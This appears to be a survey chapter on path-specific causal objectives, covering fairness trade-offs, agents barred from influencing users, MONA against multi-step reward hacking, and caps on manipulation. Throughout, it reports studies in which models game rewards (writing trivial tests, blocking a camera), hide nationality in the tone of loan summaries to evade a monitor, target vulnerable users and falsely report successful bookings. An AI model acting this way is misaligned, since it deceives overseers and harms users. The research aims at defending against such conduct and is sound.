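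Suppose an employer uses a linear formula to predict salaries, and half of the workers are men. Being a man directly adds 2 to a salary. Men also have 2 more years of experience on average, and each year adds 1. Within each sex, experience has a variance of 1.

| Effects removed | Added mean squared error | Remaining gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Direct | 1 | 2 |
| Through experience | 2 | 2 |
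| Both | 5 | 0 |

Removing the direct effect first causes a loss of 1, and then removing the effect through experience causes a further loss of 4. In the opposite order, removing the effect through experience causes a loss of 2, and removing the direct effect adds 3. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all orders, which gives 2 for the direct effect and 3 for the effect through experience. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint loss. They then divide the average reduction in the gap by the average loss. The ratio is 2/2 = 1 for the direct effect and 2/3 for the effect through experience, so blocking the path through experience causes more loss for the same reduction in the gap. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, measures the extra loss per unit when a cap is tightened slightly.

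The average is useful for ranking paths, but it can misstate how much error a particular decision adds. Removing only the direct effect adds 1, not 2. The average can be more misleading when effects offset each other. Suppose men have 2 years less experience instead of 2 more, and the variance within each sex is 0.25. Men and women then earn the same on average. Removing only the direct effect adds 1 to the error and creates a gap of 2 in favor of women. But if the employer has already removed the effect through experience, removing the direct effect lowers the error by 1. The average change in error for the direct effect is therefore zero, and the paper's convention sets its ratio to zero as well. For anyone planning to block just one path, the change in error from that step is more useful than the average.

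### Prices in real data

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to three data sets, distinguishing direct, indirect and spurious effects. They trained neural networks with a penalty on unwanted effects and searched for the smallest penalty weight at which tests on separate data no longer detected a violation. Such tests can miss violations in a small data set, which would make the estimated loss in performance from fairness too low.

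They used American census data from 2018 to predict salaries and examined the effects of gender. Removing gender's indirect effect, through family status, education and work, increased the prediction error most. Removing its direct effect reduced the gender gap most per unit of added error. In their illustration, the employer decides to remove only the direct effect.

For the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the loss was a decline in AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk to a random person who reoffends than to one who does not. Removing the direct effect of race caused almost no loss, so a court could forbid that path and keep almost all of the predictor's accuracy. Removing the indirect effect of race, through past offenses and the current charge, lowered AUROC by about 12 per cent and the racial gap in predictions by 5 per cent. Removing the spurious effect, which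 reflects age and gender, lowered AUROC by 6 per cent and the gap by 3 per cent. The ratio of the reduction in the gap to the loss in AUROC was about 0.4 for the indirect effect and 0.5 for the spurious effect, but these ratios are too close to rank reliably from rounded figures.

In data on credit card customers, the direct and spurious effects of gender were close to zero. Removing the indirect effect lowered AUROC by 5 per cent and reduced the gap by 1.5 per cent. In the illustration, the bank keeps this effect because it considers customers' financial behavior a legitimate basis for predicting default. The ratio of these two changes measures the trade-off in blocking a path, but the bank still has to decide whether the path is legitimate.

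Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict when fairness is defined causally. They note that studies that find no conflict often use criteria that a perfect predictor would satisfy, such as equalized odds. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) argues instead that adjusting the data before training can overcome such trade-offs.

Whether a path constraint makes predictions worse depends on which outcomes they are supposed to match, because the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination. In the first salary example, suppose the 2 that men receive directly is discriminatory. Removing it adds 1 to the error measured against actual salaries. Apart from a constant, however, the new formula predicts what people would earn without discrimination as accurately as the old formula predicted their actual pay, so the added error reflects only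 disagreement with discriminatory salaries. But if experience really makes workers more productive, ignoring the effect through experience makes the predictions worse even in a world without discrimination.

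## Training agents that gain nothing from influencing people (from 2022)

The designer of a news recommender may know the value of a click and the cost of streaming a video, but not which political views users should hold. Leaving those views out of the reward does not protect them, because the recommender can get more clicks by making users' tastes more predictable. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a way to train AI agents that gain nothing from such influence. They held the forbidden path at a reference value, as researchers had done for HIV drugs, and adapted this objective to agents that act repeatedly in an environment that responds to them.

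### Delicate state

The method divides the environment's state into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. *Delicate state* is subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate attempts to change it can easily cause harm. A user's political beliefs are an example.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no accepted ranking of its values, or it may be unethical to build one into a machine. The designers may have a ranking in mind but describe it badly. An agent may be able to disable the reward, for instance by rewriting the program that computes it. The law may forbid deliberately influencing the state, for example if it is the price of an asset. Designers may want to separate roles, as when a judge applies the law without considering the political consequences.

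Removing an agent's reason to influence Z makes the agent safe only if Z is also *stable*, meaning that actions with other aims rarely harm it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. Observing harmless side effects cannot prove that a state is stable, although a single harmful one can show that it is not.

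### Control incentives

An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if it could gain utility by changing that variable through its action. Formally, the incentive exists if expected utility under the agent's best policy changes when only that variable is set to the value it would have had under another action. In the coaching app, holding the belief at its reference value lowers the expected utility of the best action, the guilt message, from 5 to 2, so the app has a control incentive over the belief.

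A causal graph allows a control incentive over a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the action through the variable to the utility. The app's graph contains such a chain, A → M → Y. Removing either arrow would remove the incentive. The operator cannot stop messages from affecting beliefs, or beliefs from affecting sales, but can train the agent on a model that omits one of the arrows.

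### Why the incentive disappears

Let a' be the reference action, which Farquhar and colleagues call the default action, and let U be the sum of the agent's rewards from now on. The *path-specific objective* for an action a is

E[U(a, Z(a'))],

where Z(a') is the whole future course of the delicate state after the default action. The robust state responds to a in the usual way. Later actions follow the policy that the agent currently expects to use.

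In the causal graph, this removes the arrows from the agent's actions to the delicate state and from the robust state to the delicate state. The second group matters because actions can also affect the delicate state indirectly, through the robust state. Suppose an exercise plan makes a user fitter, and being fitter changes whether she believes she can cope without the app. The plan then affects her belief even if the message itself does not.

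The proof that the control incentive disappears is short:

1. In the altered graph, no chain of arrows leads from the action to Z. By the graphical test, an agent that maximizes utility in the altered model has no control incentive over Z.
2. By Pearl's definition, an action's path-specific effect in the real model equals its total effect in the altered one.
3. An agent that maximizes the path-specific objective therefore behaves like an ordinary utility maximizer in the altered model, and has the incentives of that model.

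The effect is measured relative to the default action. This subtracts the same amount from every action's score, so it does not change the ranking.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent with no incentive to change the delicate state may still change it systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else.

### Choosing the comparison value

To use the objective, designers must estimate how the delicate state would develop after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy the designers trust, but this requires a good model of the whole system. The second is to assume a natural drift, such as slow growth in each user's favorite interest. The simplest is to freeze the state at its current value, which works if the state would change little anyway.

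Whichever method the designers choose, the agent's action must not affect the estimate. If an operator estimated users' "natural" beliefs from a survey completed after they received the agent's messages, a message that changed their answers would also change the agent's score, which would restore the forbidden path. The estimate should not depend on the agent's current policy either, because the objective would then shift during training and the usual convergence guarantees would not apply. Taylor's 2016 formula has this dependence, so its solutions are equilibria.

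### Why the method needs a simulator

No experiment can measure these path-specific effects over more than one step, because the graph then contains a kite, in which one variable lies on both a forbidden and a permitted path. That variable could be how often a user opens the app tomorrow, which affects both her later beliefs and her later purchases.

A programmer can simulate the same user twice, with different messages but the same random numbers, and combine the results. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute the objective in simulation, and add that milder assumptions might give bounds in some other cases. Even an inaccurate simulation removes the control incentive, because removing it requires only that the action cannot affect the comparison value. But the agent then plans for users who differ from the real ones.

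### The person on the path

The first experiment is a game in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but the agent can't take it while a person is blocking it. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns no reward but opens the short way. The person's position is the delicate state, and the path-specific agent's objective holds it fixed.

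| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward minus 11 for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pushes, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last column includes a penalty that the researchers used to judge the results but not to train these agents. Under the path-specific objective, the agent gains nothing by pushing the person, because its calculations keep the person on the path. The third agent sometimes pushes the person by accident, in about one run in 20, judging by the difference between its two scores. It then takes the short way, because the person's frozen position is now the river. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable, since the agent responds to changes without trying to cause them.

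However, the objective removes the agent's incentive to push the person without giving it a reason not to. Unless delay lowers the score, pushing the person and then taking the long way also scores 1 under this objective, so the agent has no reason to prefer leaving at once. If it did push, the short way would be open at the next step, and the agent would take it and earn 10.

The choice of default action matters too. If the default were to push, the comparison value would put the person in the river from the next step on. Pushing and waiting would then both score 10, and the long way would score 1. An agent that waited would stand in front of the person indefinitely, because it would expect a path to open and none would.

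### Drifting preferences

The second experiment uses a simulated recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which studied how a change in the training method can reveal an incentive that had no effect before. If a recommender learns only from its latest predictions, training doesn't encourage it to change its users, because the benefit comes later. But designers sometimes add *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners whose users have become more predictable then tend to spread, although nobody rewarded them for changing users. In the simulation, adding population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

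Farquhar and colleagues simulated recommenders serving 10 types of article to 10 types of user over 2,000 steps, with some recommenders copied every 10 steps. In the simulation, users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. They treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as robust, because they considered it fair to win loyalty through good service. They applied the path-specific objective to the score that decides which recommenders to copy, calculating it with the comparison value for users' preferences instead of their actual preferences.

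They tried all three kinds of comparison value, using a recommender that picks articles at random as the trusted policy. Over 100 runs, each version slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before. The trusted policy did slightly better than the other two, and no version added more than 15 per cent to the training time.

None of them stopped users' preferences from drifting. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, because the simulated users grow to like what they see. An accurate recommender changes them faster, since it keeps showing users the same topics. Preferences in this simulation are therefore not stable, and removing the control incentive does not protect them. The experiment also did not measure whether users ended up better off, because the researchers did not know which preferences would be desirable.

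### Earlier proposals in the same scheme

Several earlier proposals also replace a delicate state with a value that the agent's action does not control. For example, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it cannot benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the recommender simulation. Farquhar and colleagues found that context swapping slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift, but eventually made the recommender more accurate and increased the drift.

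*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops *decoupled approval*, which protects the feedback that an agent learns from. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. Suppose one possible action is to press a button that adds 10 to every rating. The bonus raises the ratings of good and bad actions equally often, so it cancels out on average. In a three-dimensional simulation, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while decoupled agents did not and still performed the task well. But the cancellation requires tampering to raise all ratings equally, so the guarantee would fail if an agent could make the supervisor favor one particular action.

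The table includes two further proposals by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

| Proposal | Delicate state | Comparison value | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a channel (2016) | The channel | The channel under the agent's own policy | Mostly single decisions |
| Context swapping | The user population | Another copy of the environment | Learners return to the same copies, and the copies drift apart |
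| Decoupled approval | The feedback mechanism | A second draw from the agent's own policy | Tampering must affect all ratings equally |
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | Preferences at the start | Preferences must change little by themselves |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward function | The reward function under another policy | The reward function must not affect the rest of the environment |

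### Losing useful influence

An agent that gains nothing from influencing people also gains nothing from teaching or informing them. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a player who is strong 90 per cent of the time must defend or retreat, and an opponent wants to attack only if the player is weak. The player gains 2 by avoiding an attack and 1 by choosing the action that suits its strength. With ordinary training, the player always defends, which deceives the opponent when the player is weak. When the researchers removed the player's effect on the opponent's decision, the player learned to retreat when weak and defend when strong.

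In the second game, one player knows a number and the other has to guess it. The first player is rewarded only through the other's guess, usually when the guess is correct but sometimes when it is wrong in a particular way. A path-specific objective removes all of this reward, so the agent learns nothing, not even to report the number honestly. A tutoring agent would have the same problem if its designers treated all of a student's beliefs as delicate.

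Sahbane and colleagues found that another method, *shielding*, produced the best honest policy in both games. Shielding checks each new policy for deception during training and rejects those that deceive. But the check went through every possible case, which is feasible only in very small games. Shielding also requires a definition of deception, whereas the path-specific objective requires only a causal graph and a comparison value.

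### One step at a time

Path-specific objectives require designers to identify the delicate state and simulate it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead removes the agent's incentives to influence anything in later steps. The method aims to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the gap in monitoring.

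In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, including those many steps later. A MONA agent instead chooses the action that maximizes

r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward in state s, and the approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only to the extent that the overseer can see why each step is worthwhile. By the same graphical test as before, it has a control incentive over the immediate result, the current reward and the current approval, but not over later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

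In the coaching app, MONA differs from a path-specific objective because its scores depend on when revenue arrives. Suppose the extra revenue from a user's belief arrives the day after the message. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the guilt message its full value of 5. MONA counts only the immediate gain, so before approval is added, the standard message scores 0, the plan 2 and the guilt message 1. If the revenue arrived on the same day, the guilt message would score 5 again, and only a low enough approval could stop the agent from sending it. A path-specific objective would exclude the revenue caused by the belief in either case.

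One theorem shows that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the future reward the expert would obtain after the action. Another shows that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy. Both theorems measure performance by the reward as written, so if that reward can be hacked, the second kind of approval would encourage the hack.

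### Coding, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the coding task, the model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that had to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Training used 649 problems and evaluation used 500. The researchers prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because it otherwise performed too well to show any improvement.

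After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

In the loan task, the model summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. In the artificial data, the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The rewarded decision earned 1 point and the other earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

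The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference. The researchers ran each method five times.

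This is good evidence that MONA stops later rewards from shaping earlier steps. It is weaker evidence that approval can teach good first steps, because the monitor gave every summary almost the same rating. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the results hardly changed. The researchers suggest the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. A fourth setting, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce the expected collusion.

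The third setting was a 4 × 4 grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent is supposed to push in only one. But it can block the camera with one box and then push in both. When approval came from a policy that performs the task as intended, an agent that optimized a single step did not block the camera, and hacking became more common as the agent optimized over more steps. With less accurate approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to perform well. MONA also corrected an agent that started out using the hack.

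*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyzed the published data from this setting and then replaced the exact approval with a learned one.

| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row provides little evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few opportunities to hack it. That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. With more training, the agent might learn either the task or the hack.

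### Where approval comes from

The overseer must not base approval on the action's actual outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this in the loan task by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and using the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The model being trained learned to steer the fixed copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions. Path-specific objectives can fail in the same way if the agent's action affects the comparison value.

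The safest form of approval is the overseer's own prediction of whether the action would help the overseer finish the task. This restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. The researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task, without seeing what the agent does next. Delegating the prediction to someone more capable allows more ambitious plans but adds a risk. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward without saying why.

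MONA can also prevent an agent from finding good strategies that no overseer understands. The researchers cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake. They therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025, and proposed it for later systems whose hacks people might be unable to detect. Even then, MONA is not guaranteed to prevent hacks, because an agent can take the first step of one for other reasons.

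### Later evidence from language models

There seem to be no published tests of path-specific objectives on language models, and none of MONA beyond the original two. Some studies from 2026 examine assumptions behind these methods, including the assumption that behavior depends on incentives. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that language-model agents rarely broke rules to complete a task, but did so more often when the violation was more useful or indispensable. Raising the stakes had less effect. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), stating an incentive in the prompt did not change models' behavior, but building it into the rules of the task did. Both studies varied the situation of an already trained model, so they support the assumption only indirectly.

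Training over whole episodes can also favor steps that look worse individually. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the reward for whole coding episodes rose by 0.331 during training, while the average reward for single steps fell by 0.097. An overseer who approved each step separately might have prevented this drop, but might also have blocked useful preparation, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

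MONA leaves some hacks in place. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models on conversations in which a reward model scored every reply. The models learned some of the same hacks as in training on single replies, such as asking several questions at once. Asking several questions takes only one step, so MONA would not remove the incentive for it.

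The approval may be easy to exploit. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on a mixture of the final result and a judge's ratings of its steps. The ratings rose while the results got worse. The agent kept gathering evidence without finishing, and 44.1 per cent of its attempts hit the length limit, compared with 0.3 per cent when training used only the final result. Gradually reducing the weight of the ratings solved the problem, but the designers of a MONA agent could not do this, because it would shift training back toward the outcomes that MONA is meant to exclude.

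## How well a capped path effect describes an agent barred from influencing people

A path-specific objective removes an agent's reason to influence people, whereas a cap limits how much the agent can gain by influencing them. Neither is quite the same as barring that influence, and the two can lead to very different actions.

### Incentive and effect

Suppose the coaching app gets a fourth option, daily coaching, in which it tells the user every morning exactly what to do. Of the users who get it, 90 per cent come to believe they cannot cope without the app. Apart from that belief, daily coaching is worth more than any other message (d = 3). Its total value is 3 + 5 × 0.9 = 7.5, and its effect through the belief is 5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 3.5.

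With the belief held at its reference value, daily coaching scores 4 and the exercise plan scores 3, so an agent with a path-specific objective gives everyone daily coaching. The agent has no control incentive over the belief, since it would make the same choice if the belief never changed. But its users become even more dependent than they would after the guilt message.

A cap of 1 prevents this. The best policy then offers daily coaching one time in six and the exercise plan otherwise, for an average effect of 3.5 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 5/6 = 1.

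| Objective | Choice among the original messages | Effect | Choice with daily coaching added | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | Guilt message | 3 | Daily coaching | 3.5 |
| Belief held at reference | Exercise plan | 0.5 | Daily coaching | 3.5 |
| Total value, cap of 1 | Guilt message 1/5, plan 4/5 | 1 | Daily coaching 1/6, plan 5/6 | 1 |
| Belief held at reference, cap of 1 | Exercise plan | 0.5 | Daily coaching 1/6, plan 5/6 | 1 |

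The combination in the last row comes closest to the ordinary idea of an agent that does not try to influence people and does not influence them much by accident. Under it, the agent never sends the guilt message, whose only advantage over the plan is its effect on the belief, and the side effects of daily coaching are limited. The combination differs from the cap alone only when an agent under the cap alone would use part of its allowance in order to influence people. If both objectives lead to policies that use the whole allowance, those policies are the same, because total value then equals the path-specific score plus a constant.

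A cap alone still leaves the agent an incentive to manage beliefs, sometimes by making users less dependent. Suppose the operator could change the exercise plan so that it no longer affected the belief. The plan's value would fall from 3.5 to 3, but the reduced dependence among its users would leave room under the cap for more dependence among users offered daily coaching. The operator could then offer coaching two times in seven, raising the policy's value from 4.17 to 4.29.

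These results follow from the definitions, but the recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues is an observed case of the same problem, because users' preferences kept drifting after the control incentive was gone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a broader definition of incentive that covers such cases. Under it, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how a person's preferences, beliefs or emotions develop, compared with a policy that does nothing. If the standard message counts as doing nothing, the path-specific objective creates such an incentive even without daily coaching, because the exercise plan also makes the belief more common.

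### The payoff from a belief and the belief itself

In the app, each additional percentage point of users who hold the belief adds 0.05 to the payoff, so capping the payoff through the belief at 1 limits the rise in the share of believers to 20 points. But that figure depends on how the operator makes money. If users paid a flat fee and believers brought in nothing extra, no message would affect the payoff through the belief, and even a cap of zero would permit daily coaching for everyone. A cap on the payoff can also forbid harmless influence that is profitable, such as truthfully telling a user that a race she wants to enter is about to sell out.

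An operator who wants to protect users can instead cap the change in the belief itself. This is an ordinary effect, like the effect on adverse events that Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues limit. The operator can measure it in a randomized experiment without making a cross-world assumption or knowing how the belief affects revenue. Daily coaching changes the belief by 0.7, slightly more than the guilt message does.

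Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured such effects in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, using nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their views on a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. They then either discussed it with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read a set of cards, and rated their views again. On public policy, the model changed views more often than the cards did. Results varied by subject and country, and Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. An operator who checks a cap in one population therefore cannot assume that it holds in another.

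Distinguishing manipulation from useful information is harder. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, but their measure of belief change also counts persuasion by good arguments. They also counted eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt and fear. When the researchers told the model to use such cues, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained them. When they gave it the same goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive, 8.8 per cent did. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed views on public policy. In finance and health, the version with explicit instructions did better on some measures. The size of a change in belief is therefore a poor guide to how the model produced it.

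A cap on manipulation alone would have to distinguish a message's effect on belief through pressure from its effect through reasons. The effect through pressure is another path-specific effect, and an experiment can measure it only if the message can be split into parts, as in the nicotine-free cigarette example. An operator could test a message with and without its guilt-inducing sentence. But a reminder that a user's father died young of heart disease gives her a reason and frightens her with the same words, so it can't be split this way.

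*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a criterion that limits error rather than change. It prohibits any policy expected to make a person's factual beliefs less accurate, if those beliefs shape her preferences. An agent could therefore teach her but not lie to her. The criterion might also allow daily coaching that leaves a user dependent on an app. After a year of following instructions, she may be unable to plan her own training, so her belief that she cannot cope without the app would be accurate.

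### Choosing actions also selects errors

An agent chooses its messages, whereas a firm that limits the effect of gender on hiring does not choose its applicants' genders. The agent tends to choose messages whose forbidden effects have been underestimated, because these are the harmful messages that appear to meet the cap.

Suppose 100 possible actions all have a true effect of 2, the cap is 1, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. An action appears to meet the cap only if its estimate is at least two standard deviations too low, which has a probability of 2.3 per cent. The probability that at least one of the 100 appears to meet it is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. With ten actions it would be 21 per cent. The agent needs only one such action, because it can use it on everybody. Similar messages tend to have similar errors,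 which would lower these probabilities.

A safety margin large enough to keep out actions above the cap can also exclude almost all others. If the operator wants at most a 5 per cent chance that any of 100 actions just above the cap will pass, it must accept only estimates below −0.64. An action with no effect would then fail nine times out of ten. With 25 times as much data, the standard deviation would fall to 0.1 and the threshold would rise to 0.67. The exercise plan, with its effect of 0.5, would then pass about 96 per cent of the time.

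Testing the chosen action again on new users takes fewer resources. An action with a true effect of 2 would pass the second test only 2.3 per cent of the time. This protection weakens if the agent can keep proposing replacements until one passes.

The difference from fairness is one of degree, because a method that searches through many hiring rules also benefits from errors in the estimated effect of gender. But an agent that writes its own messages has practically unlimited actions to choose from.

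### The few users who can be manipulated

A cap on the average effect gives little protection to a small minority. The effect through the belief is at most 5 for any user of the app, so 2 per cent of users can raise the average by at most 0.1. With a cap of 1, the operator could manipulate all of these users as strongly as possible and use only a tenth of the cap.

Under the cap, an optimizer that can identify the users most susceptible to manipulation sends them the guilt message first, because doing so gains more total value per unit of the allowance. For an ordinary user, replacing the exercise plan with the guilt message gains 0.6 per unit. For a user who would certainly form the belief after the guilt message, the switch adds 2.5 in value and uses 3.5 units, or 0.71 per unit.

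Language models can learn to tell them apart without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In most settings, the original version of the model played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down.

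In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or drug use. "Gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful habit, while the others rewarded it for sound advice. The model saw short user profiles with hints about who was gullible. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, it learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as before training.

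Further tests used equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users. When their profiles differed only in favorite color, the model learned to target users by color, and did so faster than when the profiles hinted at gullibility. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to find out the user's type during the conversation, it gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent with the others.

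The training had no cap on any path effect, so it did not test path constraints, but it shows that a model can find the users an average cap would leave exposed. Separate caps for known groups would help only if designers could identify the relevant groups in advance, and the color test suggests that a model can use any feature that happens to predict susceptibility. Susceptibility may also not be a stable trait. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), it varied with the wording and context of a message. Some effects lasted at least a week, and people with repeated exposure recovered less.

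Results from later training experiments depend on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of gameable and other users, and measured how much more harmful the replies to gameable users were. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more in the settings for general advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

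The therapist role and explicit descriptions of vulnerability seem to have made larger models more careful, but these models were also better at telling from users' writing which of them wanted validation. Safety training also mattered, since two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would learn to exploit users, and neither did the models' replies before training.

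Both studies used simulated users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) provides some evidence from a chatbot in actual use. The chatbot's developers found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They also found that models trained to predict thumbs-up were too easy to exploit as a direct training target, so they used the predictions only as an additional score for ranking replies. This confirms that real feedback can reward the wrong behavior, but it does not show that a model trained on such feedback would single out vulnerable people.

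### Missing routes and biased references

A path constraint covers only the routes that its designers include. Suppose daily coaching is worth 3 units apart from the belief, and 2 of those units arise because users stop exercising with friends and turn to the app for company. If the graph omits this route, the 2 units count as a direct effect. The calculated effect of daily coaching is then 3.5, while its effect through changes in the user is 5.5. The policy that appears to meet a cap of 1 has an actual effect of 1.33. An optimizer will favor omitted routes because gains along them do not count toward the cap.

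Williams and colleagues observed a similar substitution in a setting where a booking tool always failed and users could not see the error. After training on user feedback, the model falsely claimed that bookings had succeeded. The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. The filter blocked one form of influence but missed another, as a cap on a path effect can.

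Even if the graph is complete, a cap permits more manipulation when the reference message is itself more manipulative. Suppose the standard message left half of all users with the belief instead of a fifth, while the other messages worked as before. The effect through the belief would be −1 for the exercise plan and 2 for daily coaching. Under a cap of 1, the operator could then offer daily coaching two-thirds of the time instead of one-sixth.

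Experiments have the same problem. The cards Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group also favored one side, so a model exactly as persuasive as the cards would have had a measured effect of zero. Doing nothing is not always a good reference either. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. They also note that some people's preferences would develop harmfully without any intervention, for instance through addiction.

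### Staying close to a trusted policy

One way to avoid listing routes is to require the agent to behave much like a policy that people trust. Developers of language models often do this during reinforcement learning by limiting the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and a base model. The limit applies to everything the agent does, so it doesn't require a causal graph.

However, a limit on divergence from the base policy restricts how unusual the agent's behavior is, rather than how much it influences people. With natural logarithms, a limit of 10 lets an agent always do something that the base policy does in one conversation out of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base policy were a trusted human coach who used guilt one time in a thousand, the app could use it every time with a divergence of about 6.9. The app could also copy any influence that the coach exerts routinely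 without adding to the divergence.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem, which arises when the base policy is only a model of the trusted people. Suppose these people would never take a certain action, but the model has too little evidence to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 per cent. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people. An optimizer can exploit errors in the model, as it can with errors in estimated path effects.

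This can provably happen even with an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and favors simple ones. In a situation that has never occurred before, the imitator still assigns some probability to people switching to a new, simple behavior. An agent can therefore get nearly the highest possible reward while diverging from the imitator by only a limited amount. The bound on this divergence depends on how simple the reward and the situation are to describe, and does not grow directly with the amount of training data. More data helps only by making simple new situations rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

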